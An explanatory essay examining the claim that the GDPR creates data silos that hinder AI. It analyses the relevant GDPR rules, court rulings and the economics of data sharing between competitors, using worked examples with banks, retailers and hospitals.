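# The GDPR and data silos: why organisations keep data apart, and what privacy computing can change

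## What is a data silo, and who says the GDPR creates them?

A data silo is a body of data that one organisation or department holds and that others could use but cannot access. Chinese authors often call it a "data island". Silos matter for artificial intelligence because machine-learning models learn from examples. A hospital with few scans of a rare tumour, or a shop with no data on its customers' incomes, may build a worse model than it could by combining its data with another organisation's.

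Many computer scientists blame the law for this separation, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. *Federated Machine Learning*, a survey by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), makes a widely repeated version of this argument. It also names commercial rivalry as a further cause and proposes a technical solution.

### Silos between companies, departments and countries

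The standard example of a silo between companies also comes from them. A bank and an online retailer operate in the same city, so most residents are customers of both. The bank knows what these people earn and spend and how good their credit is, and the retailer knows what they browse and buy. Both companies would like one model that predicts purchases, which would work best with all of this information about each customer.

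Yang, in *GDPR, Data Shortage and AI*, a set of slides from early 2019, gives a toy version with numbers. The retailer has seven customers and three columns of figures about each. The bank also has seven customers, with two columns of figures and a yes-or-no column that holds the outcome to predict. Only four people appear in both tables. The retailer in this version cannot train a model at all, since it never sees the outcome. (If the model is to predict sales in the retailer's own shop, the positions reverse: the retailer has the outcome and the bank lacks it.)

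Silos also exist within single companies. Yang and colleagues write that combining data from two departments of the same firm "faces heavy resistance", which they attribute to the same causes that keep data apart between firms. Delgado Fernandez, Brennecke and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning*, mention financial firms where formal rules bar units from sharing data with each other.

Borders create a third kind of silo. Telephone companies hold subscriber identities, call records and location logs. *The Case for a Horizontal Federated AI operating System for Telcos* (2025) attributes their difficulty in pooling these across countries to the GDPR in Europe and to data-localisation rules in India, Brazil and the Middle East, which keep data inside a country. Yang and colleagues also give a cross-border example, a bank in China and an online retailer in the United States, but the difficulty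 they discuss is statistical, because the two firms have few customers in common and record mostly different things about them.

### The GDPR in outline

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) replaced a 1995 directive and has applied since 25 May 2018. Its title covers both the protection of people whose data others process and the free movement of that data, but discussions of silos often omit the second. Member states had implemented the old directive in different ways, and the GDPR's preamble describes those differences as a possible obstacle to the flow of data across the Union. Article 1 therefore says that data protection is not a ground for restricting the movement of personal data within the EU. The legislators meant the GDPR to remedy silos between member states. However, Article 1 does not oblige any company to share data, nor does it override the conditions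 for sharing set by the rest of the law.

The GDPR binds organisations that process personal data as part of the activities of an establishment in the EU, wherever the computers are. It also binds organisations elsewhere if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. *EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, the International Trade Administration's guide for American exporters, notes that the regulation covers companies of all sizes in all sectors. It would not normally apply to a Chinese bank whose customers all live in China, even though some Chinese authors cite the GDPR as a reason for silos.

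Four terms do most of the work.

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The European Commission's *Application of the GDPR* gives names, home addresses, internet addresses and cookie identifiers as examples; a company's registration number is not personal data. Data is pseudonymised when codes replace names but someone can still link the codes back to people with separately kept information. The GDPR covers pseudonymised data but not anonymous data. Under the preamble, data is anonymous if nobody could identify a person by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology. The European Commission uses stricter wording, saying that anonymisation must be irreversible.

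Under Article 4 of the GDPR, processing means almost anything one can do with personal data, including collection, storage, use, "disclosure by transmission" and "alignment or combination". Sending records to a partner is therefore processing, and so is matching them with the partner's own records.

A controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Two organisations that decide this together are joint controllers and must agree who is responsible for what.

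A processor handles personal data only on a controller's behalf. In the Commission's example, a brewery that hires a payroll company is the controller, and the payroll company is the processor.

In the example of the bank and the retailer, earnings, browsing histories and purchases are all personal data, and they remain so if the firms replace names with customer numbers. Each firm is the controller of its own records. If they plan a common model, they probably become joint controllers of that project. The Commission illustrates joint control with a babysitting platform and a partner firm that rents out games and films. The two run a common platform and "very often share clients' names". The Commission says they must document this arrangement, but does not suggest that the sharing is unlawful in itself.

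Breaching the GDPR can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. By January 2026 regulators had imposed about €7.1 billion in fines, with nine of the ten largest falling on big technology companies, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). Meta received the largest, €1.2 billion, in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and TikTok received one of €530 million in 2025 over transfers to China. In September 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million over its processing of location data. The Meta and TikTok cases are relevant to silos between countries, though neither was about separate organisations pooling records to train a model.

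### The argument of 2019

*Federated Machine Learning* has four authors, two of whom, Yang Liu and Tianjian Chen, worked at WeBank, a Chinese bank. The first author, Qiang Yang, is listed in the paper as a professor in Hong Kong, but the slides from the same period show WeBank's name next to the university's. The fourth, Yongxin Tong, was at Beihang University in Beijing. According to the slides, WeBank's AI department was releasing its own software for federated learning, the technique the paper recommends. The authors knew the problem from practice and had a stake in the solution.

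They begin with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players and, by their account, drew on 300,000 games. Most industries don't have comparable data. Their data is scarce or of poor quality, and it lies in "isolated islands". They say moving it to one place is "very difficult, if not impossible, in many situations" because of competition within the industry, concerns about privacy and security, and complicated administrative procedures.

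After scandals such as the leak of Facebook users' data, governments tightened their rules, and the new rules conflict with the way companies usually trade data for AI. One party collects data and passes it to a second, which cleans it and merges it with other data. A third uses the merged data to build models, which it typically sells as a service. The people whose data was collected may have no idea what the models will do, and for this reason, according to the paper, the transactions "violate laws such as the GDPR". AI developers therefore find data held in separate islands and are forbidden "in many situations" to combine it.

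As a solution, they propose federated learning, in which several data holders train one model by exchanging model updates instead of records. They expect it to "break the barriers between industries".

The paper relies on the GDPR for its argument but describes it in only a few sentences: businesses must write their user agreements in plain language, users can have their data deleted, and violators face stiff fines. None of these rules forbids a company to give data to another company. The paper's only support for a prohibition is its remark that users do not know how others will use the models. The GDPR does require organisations to tell people what they are doing with their data, but the paper cites no article and does not discuss whether better information, or a different legal justification, would make the same trade lawful. The slides make stronger claims with no better support. One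 heading calls data sharing "Difficult, Impossible or Immoral", and a later slide states that the parties cannot legally exchange raw data.

### How the claim spread

Later technical papers repeated the argument, usually in their opening paragraphs. Truong, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Preservation in Federated Learning*, list competition, "complicated administrative procedures" and data-protection law as obstacles to merging data, much like the 2019 list. Müller, Zahn and Matthes (2023), in *Unlocking the Potential of Collaborative AI*, write that laws such as the GDPR strengthen silos, and cite the same two Chinese laws as Yang and colleagues. They took the law's effect on silos as a premise and studied what makes data partnerships between companies difficult to run, using a literature review, a focus group of five people and five expert interviews.

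Some of the retellings introduce errors. *Federated Distillation* (Li, Gou and colleagues, 2024) describes the GDPR as requiring clear consent from users. Consent is only one of six grounds on which the law allows processing, and a reader who thinks it is the only one will think the GDPR is much more restrictive than it is. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) blames data silos on both the GDPR and North American security rules for the electricity grid, which have a quite different purpose. The claim was still being repeated in April 2026, when *Cooperate to Compete* named both the GDPR and the fear of losing a competitive advantage as reasons why hospitals and banks keep their data apart.

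This repetition shows that the people who build these systems believe the claim, but it is not independent evidence for it. Their belief may itself affect what their employers dare to do. Delgado Fernandez and colleagues are more careful than most. They treat regulation and competition as separate limits on sharing, and they write that European law strictly regulates how organisations share data, which is a weaker claim than saying the law forbids sharing.

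People outside engineering made the complaint too. In *The EU Needs to Reform the GDPR To Remain Competitive*, a May 2019 report for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Chivot and Castro (2019) warned that poor rules on data processing could diminish the benefits of AI. They wanted the law changed, whereas Yang and colleagues took it as given and looked for a technique that would satisfy it.

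### Five claims that can be tested

The 2019 argument has five steps. Its main tool is federated learning, but the same reasoning applies to all privacy computing, which covers any technique for computing on several parties' data without any of them handing over its raw records.

1. The law bars sharing. Data-protection law, and the GDPR in particular, forbids organisations to pool personal data for AI.
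2. Rivalry bars it too. Companies hold back data from competitors and possible competitors even where they could lawfully share it.
3. AI suffers. Models trained inside one silo are markedly worse than models trained on the combined data would be.
4. Privacy computing avoids both bars. Because raw records stay where they are, the law is satisfied and no rival gets to see them.
5. Organisations will therefore use it.

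Either of the first two links can fail without the other, and the consequences differ. If rivalry alone would stop the bank and the retailer from sharing data, loosening the GDPR would not remove their silo. If only the law prevents sharing, changing the law might do as much as any new technique. Administrative procedure, the third cause on the 2019 list, does not fit the chain well. Delgado Fernandez and colleagues point out that hospitals and public authorities with old computer systems will struggle to supply usable data for federated learning too, so a method that resolves the legal and competitive objections may still fail because the records are incompatible.

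On the third link, the 2019 paper offers an expectation but no measurement, though it does define a related quantity. Let P be the accuracy of a model trained on pooled data and F the accuracy of a federated model trained on the same data where it lies. If |F − P| < δ for some small number δ, the federated method has "δ-accuracy loss", and the paper requires F to be very close to P. This measures the accuracy lost by using federated learning instead of pooling the data. Measuring the accuracy lost to the silo also requires the accuracy of the model that each party could train alone, which the definition leaves out. Müller and colleagues add that the gap between F and P may be considerable and depends strongly on the application.

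Yang and colleagues wrote that federated learning between companies would need a fair platform and a system of incentives. They proposed recording each party's contribution, perhaps on a blockchain, so that those who supplied more data would earn more. How to keep data owners taking part is still an open research question in the slides.

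## Which GDPR rules stand in the way of sharing data?

The GDPR contains no general ban on organisations pooling personal data for AI, although the 2019 argument begins with the claim that data-protection law forbids it. Article 1(3) protects the free movement of personal data within the EU. Article 20 gives people a right to have one company send their data directly to another where this is technically feasible, if the first company processes the data by computer on the basis of consent or a contract. However, the GDPR attaches conditions to every disclosure and reuse of personal data, and a particular project may fail to meet one of them.

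Suppose the bank and the retailer are both in the EU and choose the simplest plan. The bank sends the retailer its records on the customers they share, and the retailer matches these with its own records and trains a model to predict purchases. Their lawyers would work through the rules in roughly this order.

| Rule | What the lawyers ask | Effect on the project |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis (Article 6) | Does one of six grounds cover the disclosure, and does one cover the training? | Conditional: forbidden without a ground |
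| Purpose limitation (Articles 5 and 6(4)) | Is the new use compatible with the reason for collecting the data? | Conditional: an incompatible use needs consent or a specific law |
| Data minimisation (Article 5) | Does the model need every person and every column? | Conditional: limits how much they may share |
| Notice (Articles 13 and 14) | Do customers know? | Mainly cost |
| Roles (Articles 26 and 28) | Who answers for what? | Mainly cost |
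| Impact assessment (Article 35) | How could the project harm people? | Mainly cost |
| Transfers abroad (Chapter V) | Does the data leave Europe? | None inside Europe, conditional outside it |
| Fines (Article 83) | What would a mistake cost? | Raises the price of error |

### A lawful basis for the disclosure and for the training

All processing of personal data needs at least one of the six lawful bases in Article 6. The bank discloses the data and the retailer trains a model on it, so each needs its own lawful basis. Three of the six (a legal obligation, someone's vital interests and a public task) do not apply to predicting a shop's sales. A fourth covers processing needed to perform a contract with the customer, but a bank can run a current account without telling a shop what the customer earns. The two remaining bases are consent and legitimate interests.

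Consent is the safer choice, but it is hard to obtain. It must be freely given, specific and informed, and customers can withdraw it at any time. If the bank refused to open an account for anyone who did not agree, the consent would probably not count as freely given. Many customers will ignore the request, so the model would be trained on data from fewer people, who may not be representative of the bank's customers.

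Legitimate interest allows necessary processing without consent, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh those of the controller or a third party. A project must pass all three steps of this test. Opinion 28/2024 explains how authorities should apply it to AI models. The opinion comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the heads of Europe's data-protection authorities and issues common guidance.

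1. The controller or a third party pursues a legitimate interest. The interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real rather than speculative.
2. The processing is necessary for that interest. It must actually serve the purpose, and there must be no less intrusive way of achieving it.
3. The interests, rights and freedoms of the people concerned do not override it.

The bank and the retailer should pass step 1 easily. The EDPB lists detecting fraud among its examples of legitimate interests, and selling more goods can qualify too. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a commercial interest may be legitimate, in a case about the Dutch tennis federation, which had passed its members' details to sponsors for payment.

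Step 2 is harder. In the tennis case the Court said that the federation could have asked its members first, and the bank could likewise ask its customers. The EDPB adds that using personal data is unnecessary if a model trained without it would serve the purpose. It also tells authorities to compare the planned volume of data with less intrusive alternatives that would work just as well. This complicates the 2019 argument, because privacy computing might make ordinary pooling harder to justify. If it lets the two firms train an equally good model without exchanging records, an authority could conclude that they had no need to exchange them.

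In step 3 the firms weigh their interest against the effect on customers. The EDPB lists financial data among the kinds whose use may seriously affect people, and it considers how data sets are combined and how many people are affected when judging how severe the risk is. Much depends on what customers could reasonably expect when they handed over the data, and mentioning a use in the privacy policy is not enough to show that they expected it. Most bank customers probably expect their bank to look for fraudulent payments, but few would expect it to send their salary details to a shop.

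Extra safeguards can shift the balance. The EDPB suggests letting people opt out without giving a reason, waiting between collecting the data and training on it, and replacing names with fake ones. Measures that the GDPR already requires do not count as extra. The EDPB also suggests preventing data from being combined through individual identifiers, but the purpose of this project is to link each customer's records. It accepts that this safeguard may be unsuitable where the controller can show that it reasonably needs different data about the same person.

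On this reading, a joint fraud model has a fair chance of being lawful without consent. A marketing model is much less likely to be, and under Article 21 any customer could stop the use of their data for direct marketing by objecting.

### Reusing data for a new purpose

Under purpose limitation, an organisation may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one for which it collected the data. The bank recorded salary payments in order to run accounts, and the retailer recorded browsing in order to run a shop. Unless customers consent or a specific law authorises the new use, Article 6(4) tells the controller to consider:

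- the link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context of the collection, including the relationship with the customer;
- the nature of the data;
- the possible consequences for the people concerned;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

Detecting stolen cards is closely related to running an account, so the fraud model might pass the test. The sales forecast has a weaker case, because predicting a shop's sales has little to do with a current account, the data is sensitive in the ordinary sense, and replacing names with codes would address only part of the problem. If the project fails the test, the firms need consent to proceed. This rule comes closer than any other in the table to forbidding the trade that Yang and colleagues described, in which one company collects data and others later use it to build models that the customers were never told about.

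The GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible with the original purpose, but the retailer cannot avoid the compatibility test by calling its model research. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft adopted for public consultation in April 2026, include a very similar example. A retail company analyses its online sales to find out who buys what and how often customers return, and uses the results to plan its marketing. The EDPB does not regard this as research, because the company's own marketing staff do the work, they share the results with nobody, and the aim is purely commercial.

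Even when a new purpose is compatible with the original one, it is unclear whether the controller must reconsider its lawful basis. According to the GDPR's preamble, compatible reuse needs no separate lawful basis. The EDPB, however, warns against confusing compatibility with lawfulness, and expects the controller to check whether its original basis also suits the new use. Two competent lawyers could therefore give the bank different advice.

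### Minimisation, notice and paperwork

Data minimisation limits personal data to what the purpose requires. In Yang's toy example, only four of each firm's seven customers appear in both tables. A model trained on a simple join of the two tables can learn only from those four, so if the bank sent all seven rows, it would disclose three people's finances unnecessarily. The firms would also have to justify each column. The rule makes the transfer smaller without preventing it. However, the firms must compare their customer lists to find the four customers they share, and that comparison also counts as processing personal data.

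Both firms must also tell people what they are doing with the data. The bank must inform its customers of the new purpose before it starts. Because the retailer gets the data from the bank rather than from the customers themselves, it must normally tell each person within a month what data it holds, where the data came from and why it wants the data. If the firms rely on legitimate interest, they must also draw attention to the right to object. Article 14 excuses a recipient from giving notice where that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but a retailer with its customers' email addresses could hardly claim this. The notices cost little to send, but customers may react badly to them, and a bank might not want to announce that it passes salary data to a shop.

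As joint controllers, the firms must then agree how to divide their duties and make the main points of that agreement available to customers, who can still enforce their rights against either firm. The bank could instead hire an analytics company as a processor. Article 28 requires a contract under which that company acts only on documented instructions and deletes or returns the data when the work ends. A processor that starts using the data for its own purposes becomes a controller and needs its own lawful basis.

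Using a processor can also reduce the need to move data. In another EDPB example, a university business school wants to study shoppers' behaviour. It hires the company that runs a loyalty-card scheme to analyse the card data on its behalf. The university never holds the data, but it is still the controller, because it decides what to study and how.

An impact assessment is a written study of the risks to people and the planned remedies. Article 35 requires one before any processing likely to create a high risk. European regulators have published nine warning signs and say that two are usually enough to require an assessment. The bank and the retailer show at least three: they match data sets, they work on a large scale and they use highly personal financial data. If the risk stays high despite the remedies, the two companies must consult their regulator before they begin. The process takes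 time and incurs legal fees, but it seldom stops a project that has passed the earlier tests.

Chapter V applies only when data leaves the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The bank can send the data to a company outside that area only if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects data adequately or, failing that, if the firms use safeguards such as standard contract terms or qualify for one of a few narrow exceptions. The same rule applies to transfers between two companies in the same group.

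Fines come in two tiers. The full maximum applies to breaches of the basic principles and of the rules on lawful basis, people's rights and transfers abroad. The maximum is half as much for mistakes in the joint-controller arrangement, the processor contract or the impact assessment. Organisations therefore risk the higher fine on the questions that call for the most judgement, such as whether a purpose is compatible or whether customers' interests prevail.

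### Two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals want to train a model to recognise a rare tumour on scans. All the rules above still apply, and Article 9 adds another for special category data, which includes data on health, genes, political opinions, religion, trade-union membership and sexual orientation. Article 9 prohibits processing such data unless one of ten exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not among them. The hospitals therefore need both a lawful basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9.

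Two of the exceptions suit their project. Patients can give explicit consent, or an EU or national law can permit the use of health data for research if it contains suitable safeguards. A public hospital also has fewer lawful bases to choose from, because public authorities may not rely on legitimate interest when they carry out their official tasks. They usually need a law that makes research one of those tasks.

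The research exception therefore depends heavily on national law, and Article 9(4) lets each country add further conditions for genetic, biometric and health data. The EDPB lists research provisions from Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Iceland, Italy and Sweden, and notes that it has not reviewed them. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets researchers use health data without consent if their interests considerably outweigh those of the patients, whereas the Swedish provision belongs to a law that requires ethical approval. A hospital in Munich and one in Stockholm would have to satisfy both systems before they could pool scans. In its June 2026 response to the draft guidelines, CIPL (2026), a data-policy think tank with corporate members, complained of "persistent fragmentation in national interpretation".

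On the other hand, research has advantages that the bank and the retailer lack. The EDPB proposes six factors for recognising it:

- a methodical and systematic approach;
- adherence to the ethical standards of the field;
- verifiable results that the researchers share;
- autonomy and independence, with qualified researchers;
- the aim of adding to society's general knowledge and wellbeing;
- the potential to contribute to scientific knowledge or to apply it in new ways.

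A project with all six can be presumed to be research. One that lacks some of them may still qualify, but the controller must explain why. Companies can qualify, and the researchers may have commercial aims. The hospitals should have little difficulty qualifying if they plan to publish their method and results. If one hospital builds a model only to shorten its own waiting lists and never describes it to anyone, the project would be harder to defend as research.

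Once a project counts as research, neither the hospital providing the data nor the one receiving it has to run the compatibility test. The EDPB also accepts "broad consent", by which patients agree to research in a defined area before anyone has planned the individual studies. In its example, several university hospitals make coded treatment data available through a federated database. Patients agree to the use of data from the next five years of their treatment across a range of medical fields, and an ethics committee reviews each project. In another example, a drug company, university hospitals and a private institute study a cancer treatment together by querying one another's databases through a common interface, without moving the data to one place. The EDPB treats them as joint controllers and raises no objection.

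The hospitals may find it easier to comply with purpose limitation than the bank and the retailer, even though only the hospitals start from a prohibition. That prohibition may also apply to some of the bank's and the retailer's data because, according to the EDPB, special category data includes data from which someone can deduce sensitive facts. A bank statement, for example, may show union dues, donations to a church or payments to a clinic. If the bank and the retailer use such details, they may also need an exception under Article 9, which for a sales model would almost certainly be explicit consent.

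### Why organisations may refuse to share when they could

Most of these rules require the organisation to make a judgement in advance. It must be able to show that it complied, and may learn years later that a regulator disagrees. In its opinion, the EDPB repeatedly tells authorities to decide case by case. This approach is reasonable for a law that covers every industry, but it gives a cautious lawyer little to rely on.

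Official guidance has also been slow. DLA Piper's *EDPB Guidelines on Scientific Research* (2026) notes that the EDPB announced its research guidelines in 2021 but adopted the draft only in April 2026. In its consultation response, Privacy Next objected that the draft defines research in detail while the EU's legislators are still debating whether to define it in law. A hospital that follows the draft now may have to change its practices again if the law defines research differently.

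The GDPR punishes unlawful sharing but not a refusal to share, except in cases such as an individual's request under Article 20. Under Article 82, if the bank and the retailer are both responsible for harm to a customer, the customer can claim the full amount from either. A bank that pays in full can try to recover the retailer's share, but it bears the risk that the retailer cannot pay. The bank avoids liability only if it proves that it was not responsible in any way.

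An example with invented figures shows how this can block a project that is probably lawful. Suppose the model would earn the bank €1 million. Its lawyers think the project is 95% likely to be lawful, and estimate that an adverse decision would cost €50 million in fines, compensation and lost customers. The expected loss is 0.05 × €50 million = €2.5 million, so the bank refuses. A hospital has even less reason to share its scans, because it bears the legal risk while most of the benefit of a better tumour model goes to future patients elsewhere.

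That gives organisations a motive to over-comply, that is, to refuse sharing that the law would allow. It is much less clear how often they do so. DLA Piper writes that organisations in the life sciences have long perceived data protection as a constraint, and CIPL's complaint about fragmentation is consistent with this. But both sources describe how the law looks to the firms that must follow it. DLA Piper is a law firm that advises such firms, and CIPL is a think tank that some of them fund. To measure over-compliance, someone would have to collect refused requests and have independent lawyers judge which ones the law would have allowed. Refusals are hard to find because they normally produce no court case or published decision. Even when an organisation cites the GDPR, its real reason may be that it doesn't want a competitor to have the data, since blaming the law is more polite than saying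 so.

### The case for keeping data apart

Many supporters of data protection would say that keeping data apart is one of the GDPR's purposes, not an unfortunate side effect.

The classic statement of this view is a December 1983 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on a law for a national census. The court allowed the count but struck down provisions that let officials compare the answers with local population registers and pass them to other authorities. It derived from the constitution a right to "informational self-determination", under which people can in principle decide who discloses and uses their data.

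The judges worried most that computers could join separately held files into a nearly complete picture of a person, who could neither check it nor control its use. The court therefore held that no piece of data is trivial under automated processing, because its importance depends on what others can link it to. The court also saw a danger to democracy, because people who cannot tell what others know about them may decide not to attend a meeting or join a group, in case someone records it. Its remedy was to limit the use of data to the purpose it was collected for and to keep data separate even within the state, so that one office could not freely use another's files.

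Purpose limitation in the GDPR follows the same reasoning. Under it, a customer can let the bank see her salary and the retailer see her purchases without letting anyone see both. If the two firms join their records, they learn things she told neither of them, such as how much more she could afford to pay. A defender of the rules would add that better predictions are not always in the customer's interest, and that wanting a better model does not entitle a firm to her data.

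The same concern applies inside a single company. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, barred Facebook's owner, now called Meta, from combining data it had collected about people in different places unless they agreed, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *CJEU decision in Facebook proceeding*. Meta challenged the decision, and a court in Düsseldorf asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, how to interpret the GDPR. The Court of Justice answered in July 2023 in *Meta Platforms Inc and Others v Bundeskartellamt* (2023).

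The judgment covers data from Meta's other services and from users' visits to outside websites and apps, which Meta linked to their Facebook accounts. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not forbid such linking, but it read each possible justification narrowly:

- A contract with the user justifies the linking only if it is "objectively indispensable" to the main subject of that contract.
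- Legitimate interest justifies it only if the company has told users what the interest is, the processing is strictly necessary, and users' interests do not prevail.
- Users can validly consent even when the company dominates its market, but that dominance is an important factor in deciding whether their consent was free, and the company must prove that it was.
- Linking visits to a website can count as processing special category data if it reveals, for example, someone's health or political opinions.

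The Court also allowed competition authorities to consider breaches of the GDPR when they investigate a dominant company, as long as they cooperate with the data-protection authorities. Market power is therefore another reason to keep data separate. A company that already holds the most data can strengthen its position by merging more of it, and customers who have no alternative cannot easily refuse. Fortune (2023) quoted Ursula Pachl of the European Consumer Organisation, who welcomed the judgment and wanted authorities "to consider data protection when dominant companies break antitrust rules".

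The EU has since turned this principle into a fixed rule for the largest platforms. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 applies to "gatekeepers", companies that the European Commission designates because businesses depend on them to reach customers. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from one of its main platform services with data from its other services or from third parties, unless it gives the user a specific choice and the user consents. It cannot rely on legitimate interest or on a contract. The rule doesn't affect an ordinary retailer, but Amazon, whose marketplace is a designated service, could not merge its shoppers' records with a bank's without each shopper's consent.

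Even so, neither the 1983 judgment nor the Meta case supports separating all data for every purpose. Both concern the power that comes from knowing a lot about a particular person. The sales model raises that concern because the retailer would use it on the same customers whose records it had combined. The tumour model differs because a hospital doesn't need to build a profile of a past patient to diagnose the next one. The EDPB notes that developers often design AI models to draw conclusions about people other than those in the training data. The GDPR's preamble also states that data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced against other rights. But pooling the scans would create a large collection of health records that someone could later misuse, steal or put to another purpose, and defenders of separation can object to the collection even if they accept the model.

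## Why do organisations keep data apart even where the law allows sharing?

A company may reject a data-sharing project that its lawyers have approved, because its data is worth more to it when competitors don't have it. Yang and colleagues listed competition as a cause of silos in 2019 but did not explain how it works, which economists have largely worked out. Their explanation can be tested on American hospitals, because some have withheld records that the main American privacy law lets them exchange.

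### What a company loses by sharing

Data is "nonrival", meaning that any number of organisations can use the same records at once without using them up. Two banks, for example, can train fraud models on the same list of stolen cards. Jones and Tonetti (2020) argue in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* that society may therefore gain when many firms use the same data, even after allowing for the loss of privacy. But a firm that owns data may hoard it for fear of "creative destruction", in which a competitor with a better product takes over its market.

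In an earlier version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti (2019) give the example of software that helps doctors diagnose skin cancer. Software trained only on one hospital's images will be worse than software trained on images from the whole country. But a hospital may gain too little from selling its images widely, either because it fears competition or "perhaps because of legal restrictions". The example doesn't show which of the two causes matters more.

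They also show how large the loss could be, using a simple model of N firms that make self-driving cars. Every trip produces one unit of data. The data that one firm can use is

D = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N]Y

where Y is the number of trips in its own cars, x is the share of its own data that it may use, x̃ is the share of other firms' data that it may use, and α is the weight of its own data. The firm's output is its number of workers multiplied by D^η, where η measures how much data matters. Take some invented values: N = 100, α = 0.5, x = 1 and η = 0.05. The bracket equals 0.5 if the firms share nothing and 50.5 if they share everything, which is 101 times as much. Since extra trips also produce extra data, output rises by a factor of 101^(η/(1 − η)), or about 27%.

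This theoretical model shows that hoarding data can be rational for a firm while harming everyone else, but it does not measure how many firms do this. It also leaves out some of the harm that sharing can do, such as helping insurers turn away people in poor health.

### Why data is hard to sell or pool

A firm willing to sell its data still has to find a buyer. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer cannot judge what information is worth before seeing it, and has no need to pay for it afterwards. A bank cannot prove that its fraud records would improve another bank's model without letting that bank try them. It could offer a sample or ask a trusted intermediary to run the test, but the sample may be unrepresentative and the intermediary costs money.

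Sharing also puts trade secrets at risk. EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A bank can share data under a strict contract without losing this protection, but every recipient could leak the data. Payment records can reveal who a bank's best customers are and how it decides which transactions to block. Müller and colleagues cite the risk of losing control over data and intellectual property as a reason companies do not collaborate.

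Data pools also face the opposite problem: members would like to use the data without collecting any. Suppose ten hospitals could each label a set of scans for €100,000, and each set would be worth €30,000 to every hospital. One set would bring the group €300,000, but the hospital that paid for it would lose €70,000, so none would do it. A pool can require members to contribute, but they may then contribute their worst data. Designers of federated learning have proposed payment schemes to encourage contributions.

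Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and companies that exchange their plans for future prices are likely to break it. Sharing fraud records poses less risk to competition, but a data set that included each customer's fees or interest rate could help banks avoid competing on price. In 2006, however, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Spanish register through which lenders shared borrowers' credit histories. It held that such a register does not in principle restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, lenders cannot identify one another from the data, and all lenders can use the register on equal terms.

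It is less clear how competition authorities would treat a jointly trained model. Delgado Fernandez and colleagues warn that federated learning may raise antitrust questions when an alliance of large organisations dominates a market. They suggest publishing the finished model so that outsiders can use it. That might satisfy a competition authority, but the companies would lose the advantage they built the model to gain.

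Silos inside one company have causes other than competition between companies. A department that has paid to collect and clean its data usually gets no extra budget when another department uses it, and may be blamed if the data contains mistakes. Managers may also enjoy being the only people who can answer a question the board cares about. These silos should be easier to open than those between competitors, because the chief executive can order departments to share. But the chief executive has to think the order is worth the trouble, and a department that dislikes it can comply slowly.

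### Two banks and a fraud model

A data-sharing project between competitors can fail even if it would raise their combined profit. In an invented example, a large bank and a small bank consider pooling their fraud records to build a better detection model. The large bank already sees enough fraud to recognise most of it, so the model would earn it only €2 million, while the small bank would gain €8 million. But some customers chose the large bank because it was better at stopping fraud. Once the small bank catches up, some of them switch, taking €5 million of profit with them. The large bank would lose €3 million overall, so it has reason to refuse.

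| | Large bank | Small bank | Both banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better fraud detection | +2 | +8 | +10 |
| Customers who switch | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| Total | −3 | +13 | +10 |

Sharing would gain the small bank 13 and lose the large bank 3, so the large bank refuses even though the two would gain 10 overall. The small bank could pay the large bank to take part. Any payment between 3 and 13 would leave both better off, and a payment of 8 would give each a gain of 5.

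According to a 1960 argument by the economist Ronald Coase, the banks should find such a price if bargaining costs them nothing. In practice, they face several difficulties.

Neither bank knows these figures in advance, and each has a reason to misstate its own estimate. The large bank will exaggerate the number of customers it expects to lose, while the small bank will say the model is worth little. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this problem is general. If a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile, no method of bargaining can guarantee that they make every worthwhile trade unless an outsider subsidises them.

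The banks could wait and base the payment on how many customers actually switch. But the small bank would pay a penalty for every customer it won, and a competition authority might regard the contract as an agreement to divide up the market. A fixed payment avoids this problem but leaves one bank with the risk that the estimate was wrong.

The large bank must also trust the small one not to pass the data on, since the small bank could sell a copy and still keep the original. Jones and Tonetti make a related point when they explain that Coase's argument fails in their model because consumers who sell their data to one firm cannot commit to not selling it to others. They say that this is an assumption and that they could have built a model in which bargaining works.

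Banks sometimes overcome these difficulties. Jones and Tonetti mention credit bureaus, which have long let many lenders use the same data. Bureaus commonly give information only to lenders that supply it, which discourages free-riding. Sharing is also easier when the members are similar. If two equally large banks each gained 5 from a fraud model and lost about as many customers to each other as they won, neither would need a payment.

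Privacy computing does not solve the large bank's problem. If the banks train the same fraud model by federated learning, neither sees the other's records, but the small bank still gets the better model and its customers are still safer than before. The large bank still loses 5 of profit to the small bank and ends at −3.

Federated learning can remove a different cost. If the small bank received the raw records, it might pick out the large bank's most profitable customers and make them offers. Say this would cost the large bank another 1. The large bank would then end at −4 if it handed over the records and at −3 if it used federated learning, so the smallest payment it would accept falls from 4 to 3. That makes a deal somewhat easier, but the small bank would still have to pay.

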